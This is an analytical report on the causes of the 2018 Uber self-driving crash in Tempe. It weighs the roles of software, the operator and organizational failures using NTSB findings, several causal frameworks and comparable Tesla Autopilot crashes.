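Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, filed a concurring statement six days after the vote. He did not dispute the ranking, but he objected to the word "accident" because he thought the crash was "predictable and avoidable" in everything but its exact time and place.

Landsberg held several parties responsible. He criticized the operator for using a phone, Uber for not monitoring its cameras, and Herzberg for crossing in the dark away from a crosswalk. He accepted that some people would call his criticism of Herzberg victim-blaming, but said everyone has some responsibility for their own safety. He also told NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety agency, to put safety ahead of technology. The causal statement does not mention NHTSA, although the board directed two of its six recommendations to the agency.

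### Why did the operator come first?

The NTSB did not define "probable cause" in its report. Green, the human factors expert who defends Vasquez, suspects that the board followed an old convention in transportation safety. Jerome Lederer, an early US air safety official, treated the proximate cause of an accident as the probable cause and more remote causes as contributing factors. If "proximate" means closest in time, this convention favors blaming whoever was at the controls. Green cites a 2009 review of 27 NTSB investigations. In 26 of them, the stated cause was a person.

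He makes a similar point about NHTSA's often-quoted figure that human error is involved in 94 percent of crashes. The figure covers crashes that the driver had the last chance to avoid, and NHTSA itself warns against reading it as a statement of cause.

Green's best objection is that the board applied the convention inconsistently. In the same few seconds, Vasquez was looking down, Herzberg was walking into the car's path and the software was mispredicting her movement. Closeness in time therefore cannot explain why the board called Vasquez's inattention the probable cause and Herzberg's crossing a contributing factor, but left the software's error out of its statement.

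The board expected a system in development to make mistakes, but that is not a consistent reason to omit the software's error. The board also said that Uber should have expected people to cross midblock, and it still listed Herzberg's crossing.

*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) distinguishes causing an outcome from being responsible for it, and this distinction explains the ranking better. Under its definition, people are responsible for an outcome if they could have affected it and it would not have happened had they acted normally. Vasquez did not do what her job required, while the software behaved much as experimental software normally does. On this reading, the board ranked the failures by responsibility, which is close to blame, although the board says it does not assign blame.

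The disagreement is then largely about what counts as normal, which is a choice of standard and not a finding about the mechanics of the crash. Vasquez plainly fell short of Uber's written procedure. Green instead compares her behavior with what people usually do after dozens of uneventful laps, and concludes that she behaved as almost anyone would. The board accepted much of the same research on complacency but still judged her by the written procedure.

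### The software, the operator or the company?

**The software** made the first error. An operator can prevent such an error from causing harm but does not create it, and without it no intervention would have been needed. Driving safely was the purpose of the whole system, and the software was better placed than the operator to notice Herzberg because it was not subject to distraction and its sensors tracked her for 5.6 seconds.

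An expected software error can still be a cause. If a company knows that a batch of brakes is unreliable and one of them fails, the brake is still part of the explanation. The usual objection is that companies test software to find such errors, so this one was only an example of something bound to happen. That is a good reason for having safeguards, but it doesn't rule out the error as a cause.

The operator was the last safeguard and could have acted without new technology, money or permission. A comparison with Uber's other cars is another argument for treating the operator's inattention as the main cause. The same prediction rules, braking limits and single-operator policy applied to the whole fleet, and the other cars did not kill anyone that night. Only this car had someone crossing in front of it while its operator was looking down.

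The comparison would be stronger if other operators had been watching the road, but Uber checked too little video for anyone to know whether they were. If many of them often looked away, as Vasquez did, the only difference between this car and the rest of the fleet was Herzberg's presence.

Uber had reason to expect both the software failure and the operator's failure. It knew that its software was unfinished, and it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It was responsible for managing these risks together, yet it removed or weakened three backups: Volvo's automatic braking, its own emergency braking and the second person in the car. Of the NTSB's 19 findings, 11 concern Uber's system or how the company ran its tests, and only two concern the operator's conduct. Three of the 11 are about improvements after the crash.

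The number of findings about a cause is a weak measure of its importance, because the board writes findings partly to support its recommendations. A more serious objection to calling the company's failings the main cause is that they could do harm only through someone or something else. The lack of a safety manager, for example, could not cause a collision by itself, and it is hard to prove that a good manager would have prevented this death.

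### Which single repair would have saved her?

One way to test these answers is to change one factor, leave the rest as they were, and ask whether Herzberg would have lived. The table draws on the tests and calculations in earlier sections, but the likelihoods are the author's judgments.

| Single change | Would it have prevented the death? | Evidence | How firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg waits for the car to pass | Yes | Follows directly | Very firm |
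| The operator watches the road | Very likely | Clear line of sight; 2 to 4 seconds to respond | Firm, though Green disputes it |
| The software predicts the crossing | Very likely | Uber's simulation; projection from recorded positions | Fairly firm; Uber simulated only this crash |
| Volvo's automatic braking stays on | Probably | Avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations; track test | Firm for a slower impact, moderate for none |
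| Uber's system brakes fully at 1.2 seconds | Probably | Calculation from recorded speed and police brake tests | Moderate; depends on how fast the brakes respond |
| Uber removes only the one-second delay | No | Its other rules still prevent hard braking | Fairly firm |
| The car sounds an alert when the operator looks away | Probably | Record of her glances | Moderate; nobody tested it |
| A second person sits in the car | Probably | Argument from redundancy | Moderate to weak; nobody tested it |
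| Supervisors regularly check the video | Possibly | She looked down for a third of the trip | Weak; her earlier habits are unknown |
| Arizona requires a plan for inattention | Possibly | Comparison with other states | Weak; nobody has studied the effect of such rules |

An alert might have prevented the crash, but only narrowly. Uber's later camera system sounds a chime when the operator has looked away for "several seconds". Vasquez's last glance down began six seconds before impact, so if "several" means three, the chime would have sounded three seconds before impact. On the night of the crash, she braked about 1.7 seconds after looking up. If she had responded to the chime as quickly, she would have braked 1.3 seconds before impact, when the car was about 84 feet away and needed about 70 feet to stop. With a four-second threshold, she would have braked far too late to stop.

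The alert would have been most useful earlier. In roughly the last three minutes, seven of her glances away from the road lasted at least three seconds, so the chime could have sounded several times before she reached Herzberg. Her supervisor would also have received reports. She might not have put the phone away, but repeated alarms that her employer could see would have been much harder to ignore than a poster in the garage.

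The evidence is weaker for organizational causes than for causes close to the crash. Engineers can simulate a brake or measure a line of sight, but nobody can rerun Uber's test program with a better safety department. This gives investigators a reason to favor causes close to the crash, even when organizational decisions contributed just as much.

Uber's decision to switch off Volvo's braking system is an important exception, because its likely effect can be tested on a track. The case against Uber therefore rests on more than general claims about culture.

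### Why "but for" cannot settle it

The table applies the legal "but for" test, which counts an event as a cause of the death if the death would not have happened without it. The test is useful for excluding irrelevant facts, such as the missing drug tests, but much less useful for choosing a main cause, because so many events pass it.

In this crash, even trivial details pass the test. Herzberg needed about 0.4 seconds more to walk clear of the car, which had spent 7.5 minutes of its trip stopped in traffic. If it had left its last stop half a second later and otherwise driven the same way, it would probably have missed her. Nobody would call the timing of that departure the main cause, but it passes the test as well as the operator's inattention does.

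The test can also miss real causes. Kacianka gives the example of two drivers who collide at an intersection. Alice is texting and Bob runs a red light. If Bob's mistake would have caused the collision even without Alice's texting, her texting does not count as a cause under the test.

Uber's braking rules worked in a similar way. The one-second delay and the rule against braking to soften a crash were each enough to prevent useful braking, so each looks harmless if the test is whether removing it alone would have helped.

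Philosophers and lawyers have developed tests that handle such cases better. Under the NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together are sufficient for the outcome. Each braking rule counts as a cause because it belongs to a set that could keep the brakes off without the other rule.

The related INUS test describes a cause as an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is unnecessary but sufficient. Vasquez's inattention fits this description well. It was insufficient alone, because on her first lap she had looked down for much longer on the same stretch of road without causing harm. It became deadly in combination with a person crossing, a wrong prediction and restricted brakes. That combination was sufficient to cause a death but not necessary, since a test car could kill someone in other ways.

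These tests give a better list of causes but don't rank those causes, because every necessary member of the set counts equally.

### What formal analyses found

Kacianka built a small causal model of the crash that makes the same problem visible. Every variable is either true or false. The car changes course if Uber's software acts, Volvo's emergency brake acts or the driver acts, and it hits the pedestrian if it does not change course:

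T = S ∨ E ∨ D  and  P = ¬T

In a true-or-false model of the crash, the car hits the pedestrian if Uber's software, Volvo's emergency brake and the driver all fail to change its course. Action by any one of them would prevent the collision, so each missing action counts as a cause. This kind of model cannot represent one cause as larger than another.

The model is too simple to describe what happened in Tempe. It represents Uber with a single variable. When that variable is true, Uber's software changes the car's course and Volvo's brake is off. When it is false, the software does nothing and the brake works if Volvo has enabled it. In Tempe, Uber had switched off Volvo's brake and its own software also failed to act, a combination the model can't represent. The missing emergency brake therefore counts against Volvo, even though Uber had arranged for it to switch off.

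That matters little for the paper's purpose, which is to help engineers design systems in which someone is clearly accountable for failures. In another version of the model, the driver cannot influence the car and so cannot be a cause, which leaves the company clearly accountable. Kacianka observes that keeping a human in control may be attractive in practice because it makes the manufacturer's accountability less clear.

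Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility: having a task, being a cause, being legally liable and deserving moral praise or blame. Their table covers eight of the NTSB's findings on the crash, and they mark all but the emergency response as causal. Only the operator's inattention led to legal liability. They list liability for the four findings about Uber as "not tested", because prosecutors did not charge the company and it settled with the family out of court.

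Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for an operator who takes the blame for the output of an AI system that others created. The idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, but they add a way to trace how the burden reaches the operator. They draw each person, company or system with its tasks, then label the tasks that went wrong with words such as "late" or "insufficient". In their diagram of Tempe, insufficient risk analysis at Uber leads to poor software performance, which leads to a late warning that leaves the operator with less time and a harder job.

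Unlike a list of necessary conditions, the diagram shows that some failures made others more likely or more dangerous. Most of the influence ran from the company to the operator. Uber's weak risk analysis, for example, made Vasquez's inattention more dangerous, while her inattention had no effect on the analysis. Ryan and colleagues do not rank the failures, and they warn that judgments about relative importance may be highly subjective. They also drew the diagram using the accident report, so it is not evidence that the method would have exposed the problem before the crash.

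Macrae offers the most detailed classification. His 48 sources consist of 18 documents from the federal investigation, 7 from Uber and 23 press reports. He labeled each relevant event or condition in them, grouped the labels into broader patterns, and compared the patterns with existing theories of accidents. He arrived at five kinds of risk:

- **Structural** risk comes from the way parts of a system depend on each other.
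- **Organizational** risk comes from how people work and how others support and supervise them.
- **Technological** risk comes from what the equipment can and cannot do.
- **Epistemic** risk comes from how people build up knowledge, or remain ignorant, about a system.
- **Cultural** risk comes from shared values, beliefs and habits.

The categories overlap, as the one-second braking delay shows. Macrae treats it as a structural problem because it let a small disruption grow into an emergency. It is also an organizational problem, because the operator got no alert when it began, and a technological one, because it temporarily suppressed the car's response to a hazard for the sake of smoother driving. Since one decision by Uber's engineers appears under three of the five headings, counting the entries under each would not show which kind of cause mattered most.

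Macrae calls the framework provisional because it comes from one crash and some of the reporting is contested. Categories built from a single case will fit that case well. The framework is most useful as a checklist that keeps investigators from stopping at the first convincing explanation. In 2019, Stanton and colleagues had already used the crash to compare methods of accident analysis, and Macrae cites their work for the variety of safety weaknesses it revealed.

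### Better grounds for a ranking

A failure has to be more than a necessary cause of the death to count as the main one. For people who want to prevent future deaths, it makes sense to judge each failure by how easily someone could have controlled it, how clearly they could have foreseen it, and how many other accidents fixing it would prevent.

Watching the road is easy at any given moment but hard to keep up for a whole shift. Uber had more options and more time than the operator did to guard against inattention. It could have kept the second operator, reviewed a few minutes of video each week or installed an alert. Within nine months of the crash, it had put a second operator and an alert in its cars.

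Green uses a related standard, asking who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. He names Uber and Herzberg, since she could have waited as long as she liked for a gap in traffic. The standard is sensible for Uber, but Green weakens his case against the company by also arguing that most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg and that Vasquez's looking away made no difference. If that were true, a more attentive operator would probably not have saved Herzberg, and Uber's failure to keep its operators attentive could hardly be a major cause. The sight lines and distances suggest that Green is wrong about this, which would make the case against Uber stronger.

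Vasquez and Uber both knew that people crossed midblock, so both could have foreseen that looking away was dangerous. But Uber also knew, or could easily have found out, things that Vasquez could not, including how its software predicted an object's path after reclassifying it and how often other operators broke the rule against using phones.

**Future accidents.** A simple formula helps here:

expected crashes = hazards encountered × chance that the software misses one × chance that the operator misses it too

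Halving the chance of either a software failure or an operator failure halves the chance of a crash, so this calculation gives no reason to rank the software above the operator as a cause. But a repair reduces the overall risk more if it reaches more of the fleet. Vasquez was one of 254 operators in Tempe, and she had driven 73 of the fleet's roughly 50,000 trips around the route, or about 0.15 percent. Unless she was many times less attentive than her colleagues, replacing her would barely have changed the overall risk, whereas better supervision would have reached every operator.

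Repairing the prediction rules would also have helped the whole fleet, but only with hazards those rules affected. The benefit might have been smaller than the formula suggests, because the two chances are connected. As software improves, operators tend to trust it more and watch it less. A test program most needs a way to catch errors that engineers have not yet discovered, and an attentive operator or an independent braking system can do that.

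Uber ATG's management of risk is the strongest candidate for the main cause on all three grounds. Uber had detailed knowledge of its tests and direct control over them, and at least one of its decisions, switching off Volvo's automatic braking, had an effect that others could test. One could object that these grounds make the company too easy to blame, since it owned the software, hired the operator and chose the route. The same reasoning might shift the blame to Arizona, whose rules covered every developer in the state. But Arizona knew much less about how Uber ran its tests, and stricter rules might not have changed them.

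Under this ranking, Vasquez still bears some responsibility, because she could have prevented the death by watching the road. The ranking also fits the NTSB's six recommendations better than the board's causal statement does. All six recommendations were about how companies and governments manage the risks of testing, not about disciplining operators or correcting a particular software fault.

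## Does the crash show all three ages at once?

The three ages combine two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that the cause of most accidents changed from unreliable machines to human error, and then to badly run organizations. The second is that investigators started by examining machines and later examined people and organizations as well.

Investigators could have discovered the causes of accidents one layer at a time even if the mix of causes had stayed the same since 1800. But the people who investigated the Tempe crash already knew to look at all three layers, so the attention claim gives no reason to expect a new technology to go through the ages again. The progression view therefore needs the causal claim.

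### Which claim do safety writers make?

Most accounts of the three ages claim that attention shifted from one kind of cause to another. Later writers summarize James Reason's 1993 scheme as three ages of safety "concerns". Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden's 1998 chapter appeared in a book that treats the interest in management as a recent change of focus. Hollnagel and colleagues write that in the early days of commercial flying, the "focus of attention" was almost entirely on technological failures. In *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, Henriqson (2014) calls safety culture an "object of knowledge", which people trying to prevent accidents study alongside technical failure and human error. In *State of science*, Read, Shorrock and colleagues (2021) write that explanations based on human error emerged in the 1970s and supplemented investigators' earlier focus on equipment,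 which doesn't imply that people began to make more errors then.

Hollnagel makes both claims in a passage that Darby quotes. He writes that in the first age "the dominant threats to safety came from the technology", which is a claim about causes, and that the "main concern" was to find technical ways to make machinery safe, which is a claim about attention. His account of the later ages is mostly about attention. Each of those ages begins when disasters make people notice a source of risk that might have mattered just as much before.

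Reason made the clearest causal claim when he argued in 1990 that engineered defenses had left organizations as the greatest remaining danger. He also made a claim about what investigators pay attention to, noting that the official inquiries into the Zeebrugge ferry disaster and the King's Cross underground fire, both in 1987, had broken with the usual practice of concentrating on front-line staff.

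Reason's nuclear data show how much the causal claim depends on definitions. Of the 387 root causes, 52 percent were human performance problems, 33 percent were deficient designs and 7 percent were manufacturing defects. Reason added these together and concluded that people had created at least 92 percent of the causes. Counting the deficient designs and manufacturing defects as technical would put the technical share at 40 percent, in an industry that was already about 25 years old. Uber's prediction rules are also hard to classify, because they were both a software flaw and a decision by engineers.

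Reason's 1990 argument was about mature, well-defended technologies. The progression view goes beyond it by assuming that young technologies start with technical accidents. Reason thought simpler systems would probably need fewer latent failures to have an accident, because they have fewer defenses. By that reasoning, a company's mistakes are more dangerous when its technology is new.

### Problems with the sequence

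People studied human error long before the human factors age. H. W. Heinrich's *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), which Hollnagel (2010) places in the age of technology, is best known for attributing 88 percent of accidents to workers' unsafe acts.

Read and colleagues describe a wartime case in which human and technical causes were hard to separate. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist who joined a US Army Air Force laboratory in 1942, studied why Boeing B-17 bombers had so many crash landings. The switches for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and next to each other, and busy pilots retracted the landing gear by mistake. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on one control and a wedge on the other. After this and similar work on cockpits, such errors virtually disappeared.

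The accidents that mark the ages have mixed causes too. The loss of Challenger usually represents the organizational age, but it also involved a component failure. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall in *Unsafe at any AUC* that the physicist Richard Feynman used the televised hearings to show how a rubber seal failed in the cold. Some people at NASA and its contractors had known about the danger, but the organization failed to act on what they knew.

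Later writers have extended the scheme, usually by adding to the earlier ages. ARPANSA describes the organizational age as one in which safety managers saw human error and technical failures "more as a consequence than a cause". *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021) counts five stages in thinking about human error over the past century. It describes a further shift since the 2000s to Safety-II, Hollnagel's approach of studying why work usually goes well, and says that analysis now also includes society. If each new age includes the earlier ones, an investigator in the latest age has to examine everything, so it makes little sense to ask which age an accident belongs to.

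In *Safety-III*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson rejects the search for a main layer, arguing that "there is no such thing as a root cause". In her view, accidents happen when a whole system of people, machines and institutions fails to control a hazard, and investigators should ask why the system's controls did not prevent the loss. She also disputes Hollnagel's claim that safety work was mainly a reaction to past accidents until Safety-II offered an alternative. She says that prevention has always been the main aim, and that parts of her own approach are about 70 years old. If so, some engineers were already thinking about whole systems during what Hollnagel calls the age of technology.

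*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's work to AI. In this approach, a controller is any person, program or institution that is supposed to keep a process safe. It needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening and an accurate model of the process. The table is this report's own application of the last three conditions to Tempe, and the models attributed to people are inferences from what they did.

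| Controller | Way to act | What it could observe | Model of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's software | Braking, within strict limits | Herzberg's position, for 5.6 seconds | She would stand still or travel up the road |
| Safety operator | Brake and steering wheel | The road, but she was looking down | The car would probably cope |
| Uber's managers | Staffing, supervision and discipline | Video of operators, which they rarely watched | Operators would be attentive |
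| Arizona | Conditions on testing | Almost nothing, since Uber submitted no application | A person in the car was enough |

Every controller could act in some way, and each relied on a wrong model. The table describes the software and the state government in the same terms, which a division into ages cannot do.

The systems approach also has limits. Kroll and colleagues argue that safety comes from how a system's parts interact, and that accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification. That fits this crash, since nothing in the car was broken. But the prediction rules were themselves poorly designed, and better rules would very likely have saved Herzberg even with the same organization. Leveson's approach also doesn't settle the historical question, because a whole system can fail in different ways as its technology matures.

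### Sorting the NTSB's findings

To test the scheme, the author classified the NTSB's 19 findings in the table below. A finding counts as technical if it mentions a feature or limitation of the car's equipment or software, as human if it mentions the behavior, attention or workload of the operators or the pedestrian, and as organizational if it mentions how a company or government managed risk.

| Ages involved | Findings | Subject |
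|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 | Factors that the board excluded; the emergency response |
| Technical | 5 | The rule against braking to soften a crash |
| Human | 3, 9, 10 | The pedestrian's crossing; the operator's time to react; her distraction |
| Organizational | 16, 17, 18, 19 | Uber's plan for an SMS after the crash; federal and state oversight |
| Technical and organizational | 4, 6, 7, 8 | Unmanaged software limits; the need for backups; Volvo's brakes, off and then on again |
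| Human and organizational | 11, 13, 14, 15 | Complacency; unwatched video; monitoring after the crash; safety culture |
| All three | 12 | The tablet, the operator's heavier workload and the removal of her colleague |

Of the 17 findings that involve at least one age, nine involve more than one. The eight findings that matter most for the two views concern how Uber built its system or ran its tests before the crash, and seven of those eight involve more than one age. The purely organizational findings are about governments or about Uber's plans after Herzberg's death.

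A few placements are debatable. According to finding 10, the operator's distraction was a typical effect of automation complacency. Complacency is a response to a machine that seldom fails, so the finding could also count as technical, which would raise the number of mixed findings to ten. The real-time monitoring praised in finding 14 requires a camera, so that finding could also count as technical. It is already mixed, and would then involve all three ages, like finding 12.

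Among the findings, the classification failure appears only in finding 4, where the board criticizes Uber for not managing the "functional limitations" of its system and gives the failure as an example. No finding mentions the discarded tracking history or the one-second delay in braking. The board analyzed all three in detail, but under the heading "Uber ATG Safety Culture", where it also discussed the operator's glances at her phone.

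An investigator interested mainly in machines could have used the same evidence to write separate findings on the unstable labels, the lost positions and the delay. That would have made the report look much more technical.

The result depends just as much on how the findings are sorted. If each finding gets one label, based on whose conduct or what feature the board was mainly assessing, 12 are organizational, three are human and two are technical. If a finding gets a label for every layer mentioned in it, six are at least partly technical. If a bad design counts as a human failure, as in Reason's nuclear figures, none is purely technical. A count of findings therefore cannot establish which age the crash belongs to, but it does show that the board could rarely describe one of Uber's failures without mentioning another layer.

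### The argument for simultaneity

Uber's software was immature, its safety operator was working alone, and the company had no formal safety management. That these problems occurred together is some evidence for the simultaneity view. Better evidence is that each weakened safeguards that depended on the others.

The software affected the operator's alertness by working well most of the time. Leveson warns that a period without losses can increase risk, because people become overconfident and change their behavior. A car that swerved every few minutes would have kept its operator more alert.

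The operator's presence also weakened other safeguards. Uber's engineers let the software hold back braking partly because she could take over. Arizona required no written statement from Uber because its test cars always had someone inside. Uber's managers could put unfinished software on a 45 mph road because an operator was there to catch its mistakes. Each decision might have been defensible on its own, but together they made one person the backup for the software, the brakes and the regulator, so a five-second glance at a phone was enough for all three safeguards to fail.

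Uber weakened the backups for both its software and its operator, Vasquez. It switched off Volvo's automatic braking, which could have acted without her, and removed the colleague who might have been watching the road when she was not. Both decisions raised the risk without any change in the software's ability or Vasquez's behavior.

Uber's organization was immature in much the same way as its software. It had not created a safety department. It had also abandoned its earlier practice of putting two people in each car, the kind of decay people often associate with established institutions. New companies often build new technologies, so weak management and unreliable software can easily occur together.

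### Do investigators find what they look for?

Safety researchers call this problem "what you look for is what you find". For example, Sweden's nuclear industry had used the same investigation method since the 1990s, according to Hollnagel and Speziali's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008). That method gives equal attention to human, technical and organizational factors. Investigators who follow such a method will probably report all three kinds of cause in almost every incident.

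The NTSB's approach was also broad from the start. Its team in Tempe covered the highway, the vehicle, human performance, the data recorders and "motor carrier operations", meaning how a company runs its vehicles. The board then built its analysis around two safety issues, both organizational: Uber's safety culture and the lack of requirements for managing risk in road tests. However, a modern board could probably find fault with the management of any company whose operations had just caused a death.

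This objection is a good reason not to rely on the board's labels, but it is much weaker against the facts behind them. Volvo's automatic braking was off, there was one person in the car, and supervisors rarely watched the videos, whichever theory of accidents an investigator prefers. People could also test the effect of the automatic braking on a track. Nor did the board find every cause it looked for. It considered and excluded fatigue, drugs, inexperience and mechanical defects.

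That reply works less well for organizational causes, because the only organizations the board cleared were the emergency services. A fair check would compare Uber with similar developers that had not had a fatal crash. The board compared a few of Uber's practices, such as its phone policy, with normal practice, but it did not compare whole safety programs, so readers can't tell from its report how unusual Uber's management was in early 2018.

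The objection also weakens the progression view. If investigators find what they look for, records from the technical age cannot establish that technical causes were dominant then. An inspector examining a burst boiler in 1850 may never have asked who set the maintenance schedule or how long the stoker had been on duty. The causal claim therefore relies on records that may be incomplete for the reason the attention claim gives.

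Read and colleagues observe that systems thinking has not yet reached the media or the courts. In Tempe, the police and prosecutors concentrated on Vasquez, while the NTSB criticized her employer. Their priorities came from different ages, although they investigated the same crash in the same period.

### Are all three layers there by design?

Any test program with a safety operator involves software, a person and a company. Either the software or the operator could have prevented the crash, so it could happen only if both failed. It should not be surprising that both did, because crashes are a selected sample. They happen only when every effective safeguard fails, and nobody investigates the trips on which the operator braked in time.

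The design of the test guaranteed that any such collision would involve both a technical and a human failure, so finding both in Tempe is almost no evidence about AI in general. This is a strong objection to a simple version of the simultaneity view. An AI system with no human supervisor might show a different pattern of failures.

The objection does not apply to the company's failings in the same way. A crash does not require bad management, since software can miss a hazard and an operator can look away even at a well-managed company. Three layers also do not have to weaken each other. If Uber had kept Volvo's brakes on, as it did after the crash, the backup would have worked even with the operator looking at her phone. The way the layers weakened each other, rather than their mere presence, is evidence that the crash shows all three ages at once.

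### Was immature software the real problem?

A defender of the progression view could accept all of this and still argue that the technology came first. If the software had predicted Herzberg's path, nobody would have needed to watch the road. On this view, Vasquez's phone use and Uber's failure to watch its videos were dangerous only because the software was unfinished, and these failings would matter less often as it improved.

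Conversely, the software's error was dangerous only because the operator was looking down and Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off. Engineers expect unfinished software to make mistakes, and whether those mistakes injure anyone depends on where and how a company tests it. The software of March 2018 would have been far less dangerous on a closed track than where Uber chose to run it, at up to 45 mph, at night, on a road where people crossed.

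The defender is right that with better software, the operator has to intervene less often. But the benefit can be smaller than it looks, because operators of more reliable systems tend to be less attentive. Suppose that the software misses one hazard in 100 and the operator misses one in 10 of those, so that one hazard in 1,000 leads to a crash. If engineers make the software ten times better but the operator now misses half of its errors, the crash rate falls only by half, to one in 2,000. These numbers are invented, but the NTSB was worried about this mechanism.

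This mechanism gives the progression view some support, because if better automation makes people worse monitors, human failings should become more important as a technology matures. It also suggests that Uber's system was past the earliest stage of development. Its early cars had made mistakes often enough to keep operators alert. By 2018 the software was reliable enough to make an operator complacent but could still fail badly on an ordinary road.

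The crash may therefore have come from a transition between the technical and human ages, but this reading makes the progression view hard to test. If a technical accident proves that a system is young and a human one proves that it is maturing, no accident could count against the view. Its defenders would need a measure of maturity that does not depend on the causes of accidents, such as how often a person has to intervene per thousand miles.

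### Where the two views disagree

The views are partly compatible. All three kinds of cause could be present from the start while the technical share gradually falls. Tempe is evidence against only the strict version of the progression view, in which human and organizational failings become important after engineers have solved the main technical problems. The weaker version, in which the proportions change, makes different predictions from the simultaneity view. Neither view has a standard formulation, so the table gives the author's reading of both.

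| Question | Progression view | Simultaneity view |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the early accidents? | Mainly technical faults that good management could seldom have contained | Technical faults together with weak supervision and management |
| What happens as the technology matures? | The technical share of causes falls steadily | The mix changes much less, partly because updates introduce new faults |
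| How do two developers with equally immature software compare? | They have similar rates of serious accidents | The better-managed one has clearly fewer |
| Which early repairs help most? | Improvements to the software | Independent backups and better supervision, as well as improvements to the software |

The Tempe crash better fits the view that technical, human and organizational causes occur together even in a technology's early accidents. Volvo's automatic brakes, a second operator and an alert for inattention would each probably have prevented the death without any improvement to Uber's prediction software. The technical fault was serious, but Uber could have contained it with equipment and staff it already had or soon acquired.

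One crash cannot show a trend, so the Tempe crash cannot help answer the second question. It is little help with the third and fourth either. Before returning to public roads, Uber improved its software, supervision and management and cut its cars' speed to 25 mph at the same time, so even a perfect record afterward would not have shown which change was responsible.

A better test would follow several developers from their first road tests and include minor incidents and near misses, where a safeguard worked. Uber's 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode could have been included, but the NTSB did not analyze their causes as deeply as those of Herzberg's death. Researchers would also have to decide in advance whether a badly written rule counts as a technical failure or an organizational one. The classification of the only purely technical finding in Tempe, on the rule against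 braking to soften a crash, depends on that choice.

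## Do other AI incidents show the same mixture?

Uber was testing unfinished software with an employee assigned to monitor it. Other incidents involved privately owned cars, driverless taxis and, in one case, no vehicle. If technical, human and organizational failures combined in Tempe only because Uber was conducting a road test, they should occur separately more often in these other settings.

### Two deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot

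On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla Model S, traveling at 74 mph, hit the side of a truck that was turning left across a highway near Williston, Florida. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. Brown was using Autopilot, which combined cruise control that adjusted to the traffic ahead with automatic steering within a lane. Unlike Uber's system, Autopilot was already on sale, and it only assisted a driver, who had to keep watching the road.

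As in the Tempe crash, nothing was broken in Brown's Tesla. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found that Tesla had not designed its software to identify a truck crossing the car's path, so neither the collision warning nor the automatic brakes activated. A federal defect investigation found no fault peculiar to Brown's car and, according to Popular Science's *Tesla's fatal crash can't be blamed on software errors*, described the automatic brakes as a technology for avoiding rear-end collisions.

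Tesla's explanation also resembles Uber's reason for delaying its brakes. According to *Savvy* (Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, 2024), Tesla said that the camera failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky and that the radar misclassified the trailer as an overhead road sign. Tesla filtered out such signs to prevent false braking.

The NTSB found that either driver could have seen the other in time to prevent the crash. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of Brown's 41-minute trip, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed a message to hold the wheel seven times and followed the message with a chime six times. He always responded before the second, louder chime, and could then let go again for minutes. Investigators concluded that he relied too much on the automation, but they could not determine why he was not watching the road.

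Tesla's design made this easy. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to limited-access roads, which have entry and exit ramps instead of intersections. The highway near Williston had intersections, but the software treated it as a preferred road and would have allowed speeds up to 90 mph. Tesla already used map data that classified roads, so it could probably have enforced this restriction. The board also called steering-wheel sensing a poor measure of attention, because a driver can touch the wheel without looking up.

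The board ranked the causes much as it later did in Tempe. It named the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention, as the probable cause, and Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. Robert Sumwalt, the board's chairman, said more bluntly that the system gave Brown "far too much leeway", Good Morning America reported.

There is less evidence about Tesla's organization than about Uber's in the Tempe case. The report has a section on the trucking company's operations but none on how Tesla made decisions about safety. Board member Christopher Hart wrote that the crash showed what can happen when companies introduce automation "because we can", without enough thought for the people using it. His criticism concerns the product and doesn't establish whether Tesla's managers had ignored warnings, overruled engineers or not thought of the problem.

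In September 2016 Tesla tightened its warnings so that a driver who triggered three alerts would lose automatic steering for an hour or until restarting the car. A year later the board asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to limit their systems to the conditions they had designed them for.

On 25 April 2019, 19 months after that request, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a T-intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

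At the civil trial in Miami in 2025, the victims' lawyer argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did not switch it off when they showed signs of distraction. The NTSB had described two similar weaknesses after the Williston crash. McGee testified, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon and Fischer, 2025, *Jury's order for Tesla to pay $243 million in Autopilot crash*).

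Tesla replied that it warned drivers to keep their eyes on the road and that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator (Straight Arrow News' *Jury finds Tesla partially liable in deadly Autopilot crash*). Its lawyer pointed out that McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing and concluded that the dropped phone was the only cause. This argument has a similar weakness to comparing Vasquez's car with the rest of Uber's fleet. If McGee was watching the road on his earlier trips, they show that the car was safe with an attentive driver, which nobody disputed, but not whether Tesla should have planned for an inattentive one.

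The jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share, according to The Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jurors added $200 million to punish the company.

US District Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026), but it may not be final. That July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026).

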